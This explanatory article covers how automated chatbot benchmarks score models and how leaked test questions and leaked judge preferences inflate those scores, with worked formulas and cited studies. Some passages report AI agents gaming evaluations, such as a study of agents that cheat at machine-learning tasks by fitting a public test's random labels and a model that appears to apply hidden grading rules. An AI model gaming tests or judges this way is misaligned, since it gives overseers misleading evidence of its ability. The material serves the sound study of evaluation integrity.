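# Leaked test questions and leaked judging preferences in automated chatbot benchmarks

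## How does an automated chatbot benchmark produce a score?

An automated chatbot benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions and a procedure in which a language model, called the judge, grades the answers. Developers use these benchmarks because most requests people make of a chatbot have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. The term "judge" also applies to a language model that grades answers during another model's training.

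A high score is supposed to show that a model writes good answers, but two kinds of leakage can also produce one. In test-set contamination, the model's training data included the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. In objective leakage, training taught the model what the judge rewards, whether or not the model saw any of the questions. Both problems depend on how the benchmark grades answers.

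### One prompt through Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 prompts that researchers at UC Berkeley released in 2024. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they were chosen. The researchers sorted 200,000 user prompts into about 4,000 topics and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of the seven, dropped the weaker topics, and drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics. Most of the selected prompts involve technical problem-solving.

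One example in the paper asks for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. The model under test and a second model, the baseline, each write an answer. The baseline is the same for every model on the leaderboard. The first version of Arena-Hard used GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4. In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote a tune in G major and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a plainer one in C major.

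The judge then receives the prompt, the two answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B, and about a page of instructions. The instructions tell it to write its own answer first, compare both answers with that one, and correct any mistakes. It should then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where the task calls for it, creative, and note any missing information. It must finish with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

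For the folk tune, the judge wrote its own melody in D major and found no significant mistakes in either answer. It still slightly preferred GPT-4's tune because only that tune had two distinct sections. It also judged a rest in GPT-3.5's tune to be unusual for the genre. No answer key could confirm or refute this verdict, because it depends on the judge's preferences about how a folk tune looks in written notation. Another model could learn those preferences.

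The judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers in both orders and gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Arena-Hard therefore has the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

The last step is to turn the judge's verdicts into a score. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Arena-Hard uses a weighted version. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), a study of the judge in Arena-Hard's current version, reports that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one and a tie as half. Suppose a model's 1,000 judgments divide into 60 strong wins, 400 slight wins, 200 ties, 200 slight losses and 140 strong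 losses. A plain count, with ties as halves, gives it 56%. The weighted count gives it 680 wins out of 1,400, or 48.6%. The model scores below the baseline even though it wins more often than it loses, because more of its losses than its wins are strong.

The software gets to the final figure through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings. Each model *m* has a strength β*ₘ*, and the probability that it beats the baseline *b* is

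P(*m* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ₘ* − β*_b*)).

The program fits the strengths to the verdicts and converts each strength into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline gets 50% by construction. The launch post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), listed scores from 82.6 for a new GPT-4 Turbo down to 3.0 for a two-billion-parameter model from Google.

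### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, most of them simpler than Arena-Hard's. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set it out, the judge gives no verbal verdict. It produces a probability *f* that the tested model's answer *zₘ* to an instruction *x* is better than the baseline's answer *z_b*, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities:

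winrate(*m*, *b*) = 100 · E*ₓ*[*f*(*zₘ*, *z_b*, *x*)].

The order of the two answers is random. Leaderboards usually quote a version of this figure with a correction for answer length.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. In the benchmark's usual form, GPT-4 marks each reply out of ten without comparing it to a baseline, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. When Zheng and colleagues ran it, GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, scored 2.61.

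| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 805 | 80, with two turns each |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | none |
| Original judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Judge's output | one of five verdicts, in both orders | probability that the tested model is better | mark out of ten for each turn |
| Score | weighted win rate | win rate | average mark |
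| Cost per model, 2024 | $20 | $10 | $10 |

### What a developer can see in advance

Almost everything in these benchmarks is public. Anyone can download the prompts, and the papers print the judge's instructions in full. The documentation also names the judge. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval*, the software package for AlpacaEval, recommends a GPT-4 Turbo judge and runs it by default. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection includes a viewer for browsing old verdicts, and a Stanford AIMS Lab database, also called *Arena-Hard-Auto*, holds the verdicts on 72 models for all 500 prompts of the first version. The weights of judges such as GPT-4 Turbo are secret, but a developer can still pay to have the same judge evaluate any answer, with the same instructions, as often as the budget allows.

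The openness is useful because other researchers can rerun the test and check the result. It also lets anyone study both the questions and the grader before a chatbot is tested.

The current version, Arena-Hard v2.0, has 500 new hard prompts, about half coding and half mathematics, and 250 more for creative writing. The baseline for the hard prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini. Yorke reports that the documentation names Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with a statistical correction for style, and offers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an alternative, but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on a training method, instead reports creative-writing win rates with GPT-4o as the judge.

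An Arena-Hard score is therefore incomplete without the judge's name. When the benchmark launched, Li and colleagues replaced the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and kept the same answers. The score of Yi-34B, an open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6, and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 46.8 to 63.6.

The total score can also stay stable while many individual outcomes change. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the score of GPT-4.1 mini moved by only 0.18 points, yet 38.3% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss. About half of that is noise, because rerunning GPT-4.1 unchanged alters roughly a fifth of the outcomes. The rest comes from the change of judge, including differences in how the two judges were set up. Yorke chose two closely matched models to compare, so fewer outcomes would probably change with an uneven pair.

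### Predicting human votes

The designers of these benchmarks wanted a cheap way to predict how models would rank in human votes, usually those on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then Arena). By May 2025, Chatbot Arena had gathered more than three million votes on over 400 models. Its users supply their own questions, so there is no fixed test to leak. But a developer with a dozen experimental versions of a model cannot wait for thousands of people to vote on each. Li and colleagues call benchmarks a "cheap and lightweight proxy" for that kind of evaluation. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the quality one cares about.

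There is decent evidence that a model's verdicts can stand in for human ones. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on single answers to MT-Bench questions with those of 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

Whole leaderboards are usually compared using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rank orders agree and reaches 100% when they are identical. Li and colleagues compared benchmarks' rankings of 20 leading models from April 2024 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The correlation was 93.2% for Arena-Hard, 91.9% for AlpacaEval with its length correction, and 89.9% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard had a clearer advantage in telling similar models apart. It gave non-overlapping confidence intervals to 87.4% of model pairs, against 22.6% for MT-Bench.

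The most often quoted figure for Arena-Hard is higher, at 98.6%. It covers the same 20 models, after both the judge's verdicts and the human votes were corrected for length and formatting. *SPARD* repeats it when describing v2.0, but Li and colleagues measured it on the first version, which used different prompts and a different judge. Dubois and colleagues report a similar figure, 0.98, for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 38 models. All of these figures come from models that already existed, so they don't show whether the match would hold for a model trained to score well with the judge.

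### How developers train a model after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not train it to answer questions. Developers do that afterwards with a few methods, which they often combine.

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. Developers collect prompts with good written answers, and training raises the probability that the model produces those answers word by word. The answers may come from people or from another model, in which case the training is called distillation. A well-known early case is Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023). The team used 175 human-written examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for 52,000 more instructions with answers, at a cost of less than $500, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the result.

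Other methods train on comparisons instead of model answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on these pairs directly. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference point.

Preference pairs can also be used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for the answer's quality. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of automated graders, notes that a reward model scores each answer separately, whereas a pairwise judge like Arena-Hard's looks at both together.

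Reinforcement learning puts such a grader to work. The model writes its own answers, a reward model or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a common recipe. Their model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored every answer on a scale from 0 to 9. The program then computed an advantage for each answer,

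*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *rᵢ* is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation run over the eight. If four answers score 8 and four score 4, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes the former more probable and the latter less so, and the cycle starts again with new answers. In mathematics or programming a checker can often supply the reward. For an essay or a piece of advice there is usually nothing to check against, and the judge's opinion is all the training has to go on.

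Each of these methods needs answers, labels or scores, and a strong language model can supply all three. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better judges, describes LLM judges as a tool for both evaluating models and aligning them to preferences. In practice, the same few models are used at every stage. GPT-4 Turbo helped select Arena-Hard's prompts and then judged the answers to them. The first AlpacaEval compared each model with text-davinci-003, which had written Alpaca's training data. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cautions that GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, may favor models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs.

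The MT-Bench paper shows how little training it takes to raise a judged score. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on nearly eighty times as much conversation data raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but the MT-Bench score only to 6.00. Much of the early jump was surely a real improvement, since a model without chat training is poor at conversation. But the researchers thought that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style GPT-4 prefers, and that people would mostly prefer it too.

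## How does a leaked objective differ from leaked test questions?

LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score more than doubled after the model was trained on about 3,000 conversations, but the reason is not clear from the score alone. The model may have become better at conversation, or it may have picked up a style that GPT-4 rates highly. If any of the 80 test questions were among those conversations, the model could also have memorized answers to them. Looking at what goes into the score helps to tell these explanations apart.

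### The two definitions

Let *T* be the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on answer *y* to question *x*, for example 1 if the judge prefers it to the baseline's answer and 0 if not. The benchmark score is the average verdict over the set:

*J*(*T*) = average of *J*(*x*, *y*) over all questions *x* in *T*.

In these terms, test-set contamination is training information about *T*, including close copies of its questions, and objective leakage is training information about *J*.

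Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest judging whether a close copy of a test question counts as a leak by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A translated or reworded question counts because somebody needed the original to produce it, but a case report that a question-writer drew on does not, since it would have been on the web anyway.

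When a benchmark has an answer key, a leaked question often comes with its correct answer. Judged benchmarks have no key, so the leak may contain only the questions, or it may also include other models' answers and the judge's old verdicts on them, which are public for the first version of Arena-Hard. A model that trains on those verdicts gets information about both *T* and *J*.

The two leaks call for different remedies. Memorized answers are of little use on new questions, so replacing the questions removes most of the advantage from contamination. Changing the questions does nothing about objective leakage if the same judge grades the new answers.

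Angulo and colleagues exclude what they call grader gaming from their account of contamination. They ask whether an intervention gives the system information about the correct answer or only affects how the scorer treats an answer the system has already chosen. This test works well when a correct answer exists independently of the grader, but less well for a folk tune in ABC notation. There the "right" answer is whichever one the judge prefers, so knowing the judge's taste is a way of knowing the answer. It is easier to ask whether the model learned about the questions or about the judge.

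### Published names for the second leak

Contamination is an established term, but the second leak has no settled name. The published names cover different parts of it.

The best-known example of a leaked objective is preference leakage, which can occur when a model's training answers come from the judge or from a model related to it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the related judge giving the trained model a higher average score than an equally able, unrelated judge would. In machine translation research, *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when researchers use the same metric, or a related one, for both tuning and evaluation.

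*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes what search engine researchers call circularity as "leaking the evaluation signal" into the system under test, and lists it separately from the leak of a test set. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "judge gaming" for models that train on a judge's feedback and learn its biases, such as a preference for long answers.

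Benchmaxxing is the loosest term. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contrasts it with "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data. Benchmaxxing includes guessing what a grader rewards, but it also includes writing practice questions similar to the benchmark's and tuning a model to its answer format. A developer could do either of the last two without learning anything about a judge's preferences.

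A judge's bias is also different from a leak. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, point out that a judge's preference for text from its own model family is a property of the judge. It exists before anyone trains a model on the judge's scores. Leakage is a fault in the experiment that arises when training and evaluation signals overlap. In their work on ranking children's stories, one judge supplied the training scores and a judge from another model family did the final evaluation. Even without a leak, a biased judge can misrank models that never learned from it.

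### Splitting a gain into three parts

When training raises a model's benchmark score, we need two more things to tell how much of the rise is real. Let *D* be the population of questions that the benchmark is meant to represent. For Arena-Hard, *D* would be all the hard prompts users might send that would pass the same selection process. Let *Q* be true quality, measured on the same scale as the judge's verdicts. In practice, a gold standard has to stand in for *Q*, such as the share of comparisons in which human graders prefer the model's answer to the baseline's.

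Write Δ for the change from before training to after it. The gain on the benchmark is Δ*J*(*T*). Adding and subtracting Δ*J*(*D*) and Δ*Q*(*D*) leaves the total unchanged and splits it into three parts:

Δ*J*(*T*) = Δ*Q*(*D*) + [Δ*J*(*D*) − Δ*Q*(*D*)] + [Δ*J*(*T*) − Δ*J*(*D*)].

A chatbot's gain in benchmark score has three parts. The first is real improvement on questions like the benchmark's. The second, objective leakage, is how much more the judge's scores rose on those questions than true quality did. The third, contamination, is the extra gain that appears only on the benchmark's own questions.

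Here is an invented example. A model starts at 30% on every measure, and its developer then trains it further.

| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, benchmark questions: *J*(*T*) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Judge, fresh prompts: *J*(*D*) | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Humans, fresh prompts: *Q*(*D*) | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

The leaderboard shows a gain of 20 points, of which 15 remain on fresh prompts and 6 are real. Contamination therefore accounts for 20 − 15 = 5 points, and objective leakage for 15 − 6 = 9. A developer who checked only for contamination would write fresh prompts, find that 15 points remained, and wrongly conclude that most of the gain was real, when less than a third of it was.

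The identity itself is only arithmetic and always holds. The labels on the three parts depend on assumptions, and these can fail.

One assumption is that the fresh prompts are as hard as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a similar three-way split in image recognition. They rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the models kept almost the same order, and each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images rather than from a decade of research fitting models to the old test set. Measuring gains instead of levels removes a constant difference in difficulty, but it would not remove this one,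 because with a slope above 1 the third part of the identity is negative even for a model with no contamination.

The 5 points of contamination in the example could also be sampling error. With 500 prompts, each a simple win or loss, the margin of error is about four points on a single score near 50% and about six points on the difference between two such scores. Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new ImageNet images, enough to measure an accuracy to within about one point.

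The second part measures how far the judge's scores have diverged from quality, whatever the reason. A model might come to write longer answers because its human-written training data were long, and a judge that favors length would then inflate its scores even though nothing about the judge had leaked. Conversely, some of what a model learns from a judge improves its answers, and the identity counts that improvement in the first part. Establishing that a leak caused the inflation still requires examining the training data.

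The third part can mix the two leaks. Suppose a developer generates fifty answers to each benchmark question, keeps the one the judge likes best, and trains the model to reproduce it. The model has memorized answers to *T*, but *J* selected them. Human grades for the answers to the benchmark's own questions, *Q*(*T*), would separate the effects:

Δ*J*(*T*) − Δ*J*(*D*) = [Δ*Q*(*T*) − Δ*Q*(*D*)] + {[Δ*J*(*T*) − Δ*Q*(*T*)] − [Δ*J*(*D*) − Δ*Q*(*D*)]}.

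If humans in the invented example scored the benchmark answers at 38%, then 2 of the 5 points would come from better answers, though only on the memorized questions. The other 3 would come from answers that match the judge's preferences more closely than people's.

Repeated testing also adds to the third part, even if no question enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that cheat at machine-learning tasks, lists repeated scoring on the same test set as one way an evaluation signal reaches a model. One of its tasks has labels set by coin flips, so no honest method can do better than 50%. An agent can still raise its public score by adjusting its predictions until they fit those particular flips, but the gain cannot carry over to a hidden set with different flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this adaptive overfitting.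 A developer who runs twelve versions of a chatbot through Arena-Hard and releases the winner does a mild form of it. The third part of the identity includes whatever share of the winner's lead depends on those 500 prompts, and the second includes whatever share depends on the judge's general taste.

### Four combinations

The test questions and the objective can leak separately, together or not at all. Dietz and colleagues illustrate the two cases without leaked questions, with and without a leaked objective, using the top 60 search systems from a 2024 competition run by TREC, a long-standing program for testing search technology. Human assessors and Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model, both graded how relevant the retrieved passages were.

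The automated judge, Umbrela, did well when there was little or no leakage of either the test questions or the judging preferences. Few of the original systems used anything like an LLM evaluator. Umbrela's ranking differed from the human assessors' ranking on only about 8% of pairs of systems, which is a Kendall's tau of 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. One of the outliers did contain an LLM evaluator, and it scored 0.81 with Umbrela and 0.63 with the humans.

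The researchers then leaked only the objective. They re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's own grades and scored the systems again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs and tau fell to 0.63, or 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, while the human assessors gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. This is an extreme leak, since the systems had the judge's actual grades for the test and did not need to learn its preferences. The re-sorting also raised the systems' scores from the human assessors, but by much less than it raised their scores from Umbrela.

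Training can leak a judge's preferences without leaking the test questions. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al.) found that judges often favored small models trained on the judges' own answers to unrelated prompts. In an extreme case, a single irrelevant answer, repeated for every question, achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though the benchmark's questions were assumed to be private.

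Leaked questions without a leaked judge are easiest to see in tests with an answer key. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a program checks whether each solution works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a 2026 model from Baidu, was given one of these problems and allowed to keep writing after its answer, it wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, each with its official solution. It also reproduced a typo, "examble". It wrote out 96% of the benchmark's problems and solutions this way. Its HumanEval score was 100, and counting every leaked problem as wrong reduced it to 3.66. The true figure must lie between the two, because the model could presumably have solved some of those problems anyway. The leaked solutions were correct, so the high score did not depend on a grader's preferences.

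The same paper describes a case in which both leaked, involving Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges. The researchers found rules of this kind, present only in the hidden tests, in 9 of 63 tasks while the model was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

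An automatic judge did the counting, and vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so any single match could be a coincidence. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper replicates in part, found stronger evidence. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the model kept applying the old rule. The grader in that audit was a test program rather than a language model, but the structure is the same, since the model appears to have known both the task and how its work would be graded. When a chatbot benchmark's prompts, judging instructions and verdicts are all public, learning both requires no special access.

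### Training on the test's task

Training a model for the kind of task a benchmark sets, without using any of its questions, falls between leaked questions and a leaked objective. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, call this "not a malpractice" but show that it can badly distort comparisons.

They took 56 models that had been through pretraining only, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that date, developers began to report adding instructions and question-answer material to pretraining. The researchers then fitted accuracy *A* to the computing power *C* used in pretraining:

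*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c* is the point at which models start to beat it, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Next they gave every model the same additional training on the task. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GSM8K, the models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking.

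A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models lead because they memorized test questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally measure which answer a model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. The newer models had no advantage in that format, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the advantage there. The newer models had got better at multiple choice, but did not necessarily know more.

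*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extends the result to models trained for mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other groups had trained further, which scored an average of 27 points higher in published results. They then trained all the models on one solved example, followed by the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The lead almost disappeared. To check whether this result depended on training on the test questions themselves, they repeated the procedure with half the questions held back, and the scores on the two halves nearly matched. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead, so distillation can evidently teach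 more than familiarity with a test.

Sources disagree about how to classify this kind of training. Angulo and colleagues count a closely related problem, new questions built on a template the model knows well, as one of their five types of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* classifies it as benchmaxxing. The paper repeats a test in which small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the rate might have dropped because the altered tasks were harder, as the new ImageNet images were.

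In terms of the identity, task training gives information about *D*. It helps on both the benchmark and fresh prompts, so it adds nothing to the third part. Whether it belongs to the first or the second depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Skill with lettered options inflates the MMLU score if MMLU is a test of knowledge, but it is a real improvement if the aim is to find a model that can take multiple-choice exams.

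A chatbot developer who trains a model on hard technical prompts because Arena-Hard consists mostly of them is training on the test task. The model need not learn the judge's preferences if human experts write the answers, but if GPT-4.1 writes them and also judges the benchmark, the developer has leaked the objective as well.

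## How much do leaked questions raise a judged score?

Researchers have measured contamination most precisely on benchmarks with an answer key. They add test questions to the training text, then compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar ones they left out. A leak can raise accuracy by fifty points or not at all, depending on the size of the model, the number of copies and the amount of other text in training. On a judged benchmark, the gain also depends on what answers the model learns to give, because a leaked prompt does not come with a correct one.

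### Copies in the training text

If the pretraining text contains a test question followed by its answer, learning to predict the next word makes the model more likely to give that answer to that question, whether or not it could have worked the answer out. More copies strengthen this effect, and training on other text weakens it.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models from scratch. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others at random points in ordinary web text, between 4 and 144 times each. Both groups came from the same pool, so the gap in accuracy between them measures the effect of contamination alone.

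The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal", after the DeepMind model that made it well known.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
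| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Larger models memorize more from the same text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even one copy of 10,000 questions, about 0.003% of the training data, could add as much as 3 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score.

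Longer training reduces the gain from leaked questions. Twelve copies of the questions raised the 124-million-parameter model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. When it trained on fifteen times the Chinchilla amount, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Developers now usually train well past the Chinchilla amount, and Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on more than ten times that amount.

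To test whether models forget memorized questions, the researchers inserted the questions only early in training and then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of data, even questions inserted 144 times no longer made a difference in accuracy. The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, an open model about four times the size of their largest. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

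Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. An update made at step *t*₁ survives to step *t*₂ only in the proportion

*w* = ∏ (1 − γ*ᵢ*λ), for every step *i* from *t*₁ + 1 to *t*₂,

where γ*ᵢ* is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Applying it to published training schedules, Bordt and colleagues infer that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Nobody has checked this by retraining a model of Llama's size with and without the leaked questions, so it remains an extrapolation.

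### How a leak can be both strong and negligible

Earlier work had shown that benchmark scores rise with model size and with the number of leaked copies of the test. This seemed to contradict a finding that contamination hardly matters in long training runs. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the apparent contradiction by the model's capacity to memorize, which grows with its number of parameters, and the incentive, meaning how much memorizing the test would reduce the model's overall training error.

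They describe this as a dose-response relationship, as in pharmacology. The dose is the benchmark's share of the training tokens, rather than the number of copies. The response is the benchmark score, which also depends on model size.

The experiments with the 124-million-parameter model fit this account. Its Chinchilla amount is about 2.5 billion tokens, so the runs at two and fifteen times that amount used 5 billion and 37.5 billion tokens. Twelve copies of a question make up a 7.5 times smaller share of the longer run, so memorizing them reduces the average error by correspondingly less. The same number of parameters also has to fit far more text.

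The share of leaked questions in the training text does not fully explain how much they raise a score. In a variant of the forgetting experiment, Bordt and colleagues kept training the model on the same 100 million tokens. The leaked questions became a smaller and smaller share of all the text processed, but the model never completely forgot them, so complete forgetting seems to require new text. Timing also matters, since questions spread evenly through training left larger gains than questions concentrated near the beginning or the end.

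### When the model has to write out the answer

The benchmarks in those experiments only require a model to rank a few possible answers. A chatbot has to produce hundreds of words, which makes memorized material harder to use.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how leaked questions affect scores on MATH, a set of competition problems with a test portion of 5,000 questions and full solutions. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost nothing, as if they had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

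The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no matter how many copies of the original problems were in the training data.

A calculation shows why long answers need so many copies. If a model gives each next token of a memorized solution a 99% probability, it reproduces 100 tokens without a slip 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the model's error at token *t* of a solution as

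*E* + *A* · *t*^(−α).

If *E* is above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. After very heavy contamination, *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, so the errors add up to a finite total and the model can recite a solution of any length.

Recitation also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by up to a factor of 40. Later fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the error on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than ten copies, but raised it for more contaminated models, apparently because they forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

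### Gains on questions that did not leak

Those models were very small, and a model that cannot do mathematics has little to generalize from. Larger models can learn things from leaked questions that also help them answer similar questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on half the questions of a benchmark. Some runs used the exact questions, and others used reworded versions with the same content. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step answers for most of the training. On some benchmarks, the score rose by about 20% on both the half used for training and the unseen half. Scores on related benchmarks usually did not improve. A later summary of the research, *soft contamination*, reports a gain of up to 22 percentage points on unseen questions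 and similar results for two generations of Qwen models.

If training on leaked questions also helps on new questions from the same source, a comparison with fresh prompts will miss part of the leak's effect, which makes it harder to separate contamination from the rest of a score gain. The benchmarks here included logic-grid puzzles and murder mysteries that a program generates from a common pattern, so training on half of them helps a good deal with the other half. Arena-Hard's prompts come from many people and cover many topics, so the effect there may well be smaller.

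### What a judge changes

If a web crawl picks up Arena-Hard's 500 prompts without any answers, pretraining on them makes the model better at predicting the prompts, but the judge grades the answers. The model's score rises only if training also supplies answers that the judge rates highly.

Memorizing a test's answer key can produce a perfect score, but on a judged benchmark the quality of the memorized answers limits the gain. On Arena-Hard, a model that memorized the baseline's answers would tie nearly every comparison and score about 50%. One that memorized the answers of the new GPT-4 Turbo, the leader at launch, would score about 82.6%. Training on the answer the judge liked best for each prompt could raise the score further, but that would also leak the judge's preferences.

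A judged benchmark is easier to exploit in one respect, because a model doesn't have to recall a memorized answer exactly. Departing from a memorized mathematical solution usually leads to the wrong number, but a model can depart from a memorized travel blog post and still write a good one, and the judge has no reference copy to compare it with. The MATH results may therefore overstate how many leaked copies it would take to raise a judged score.

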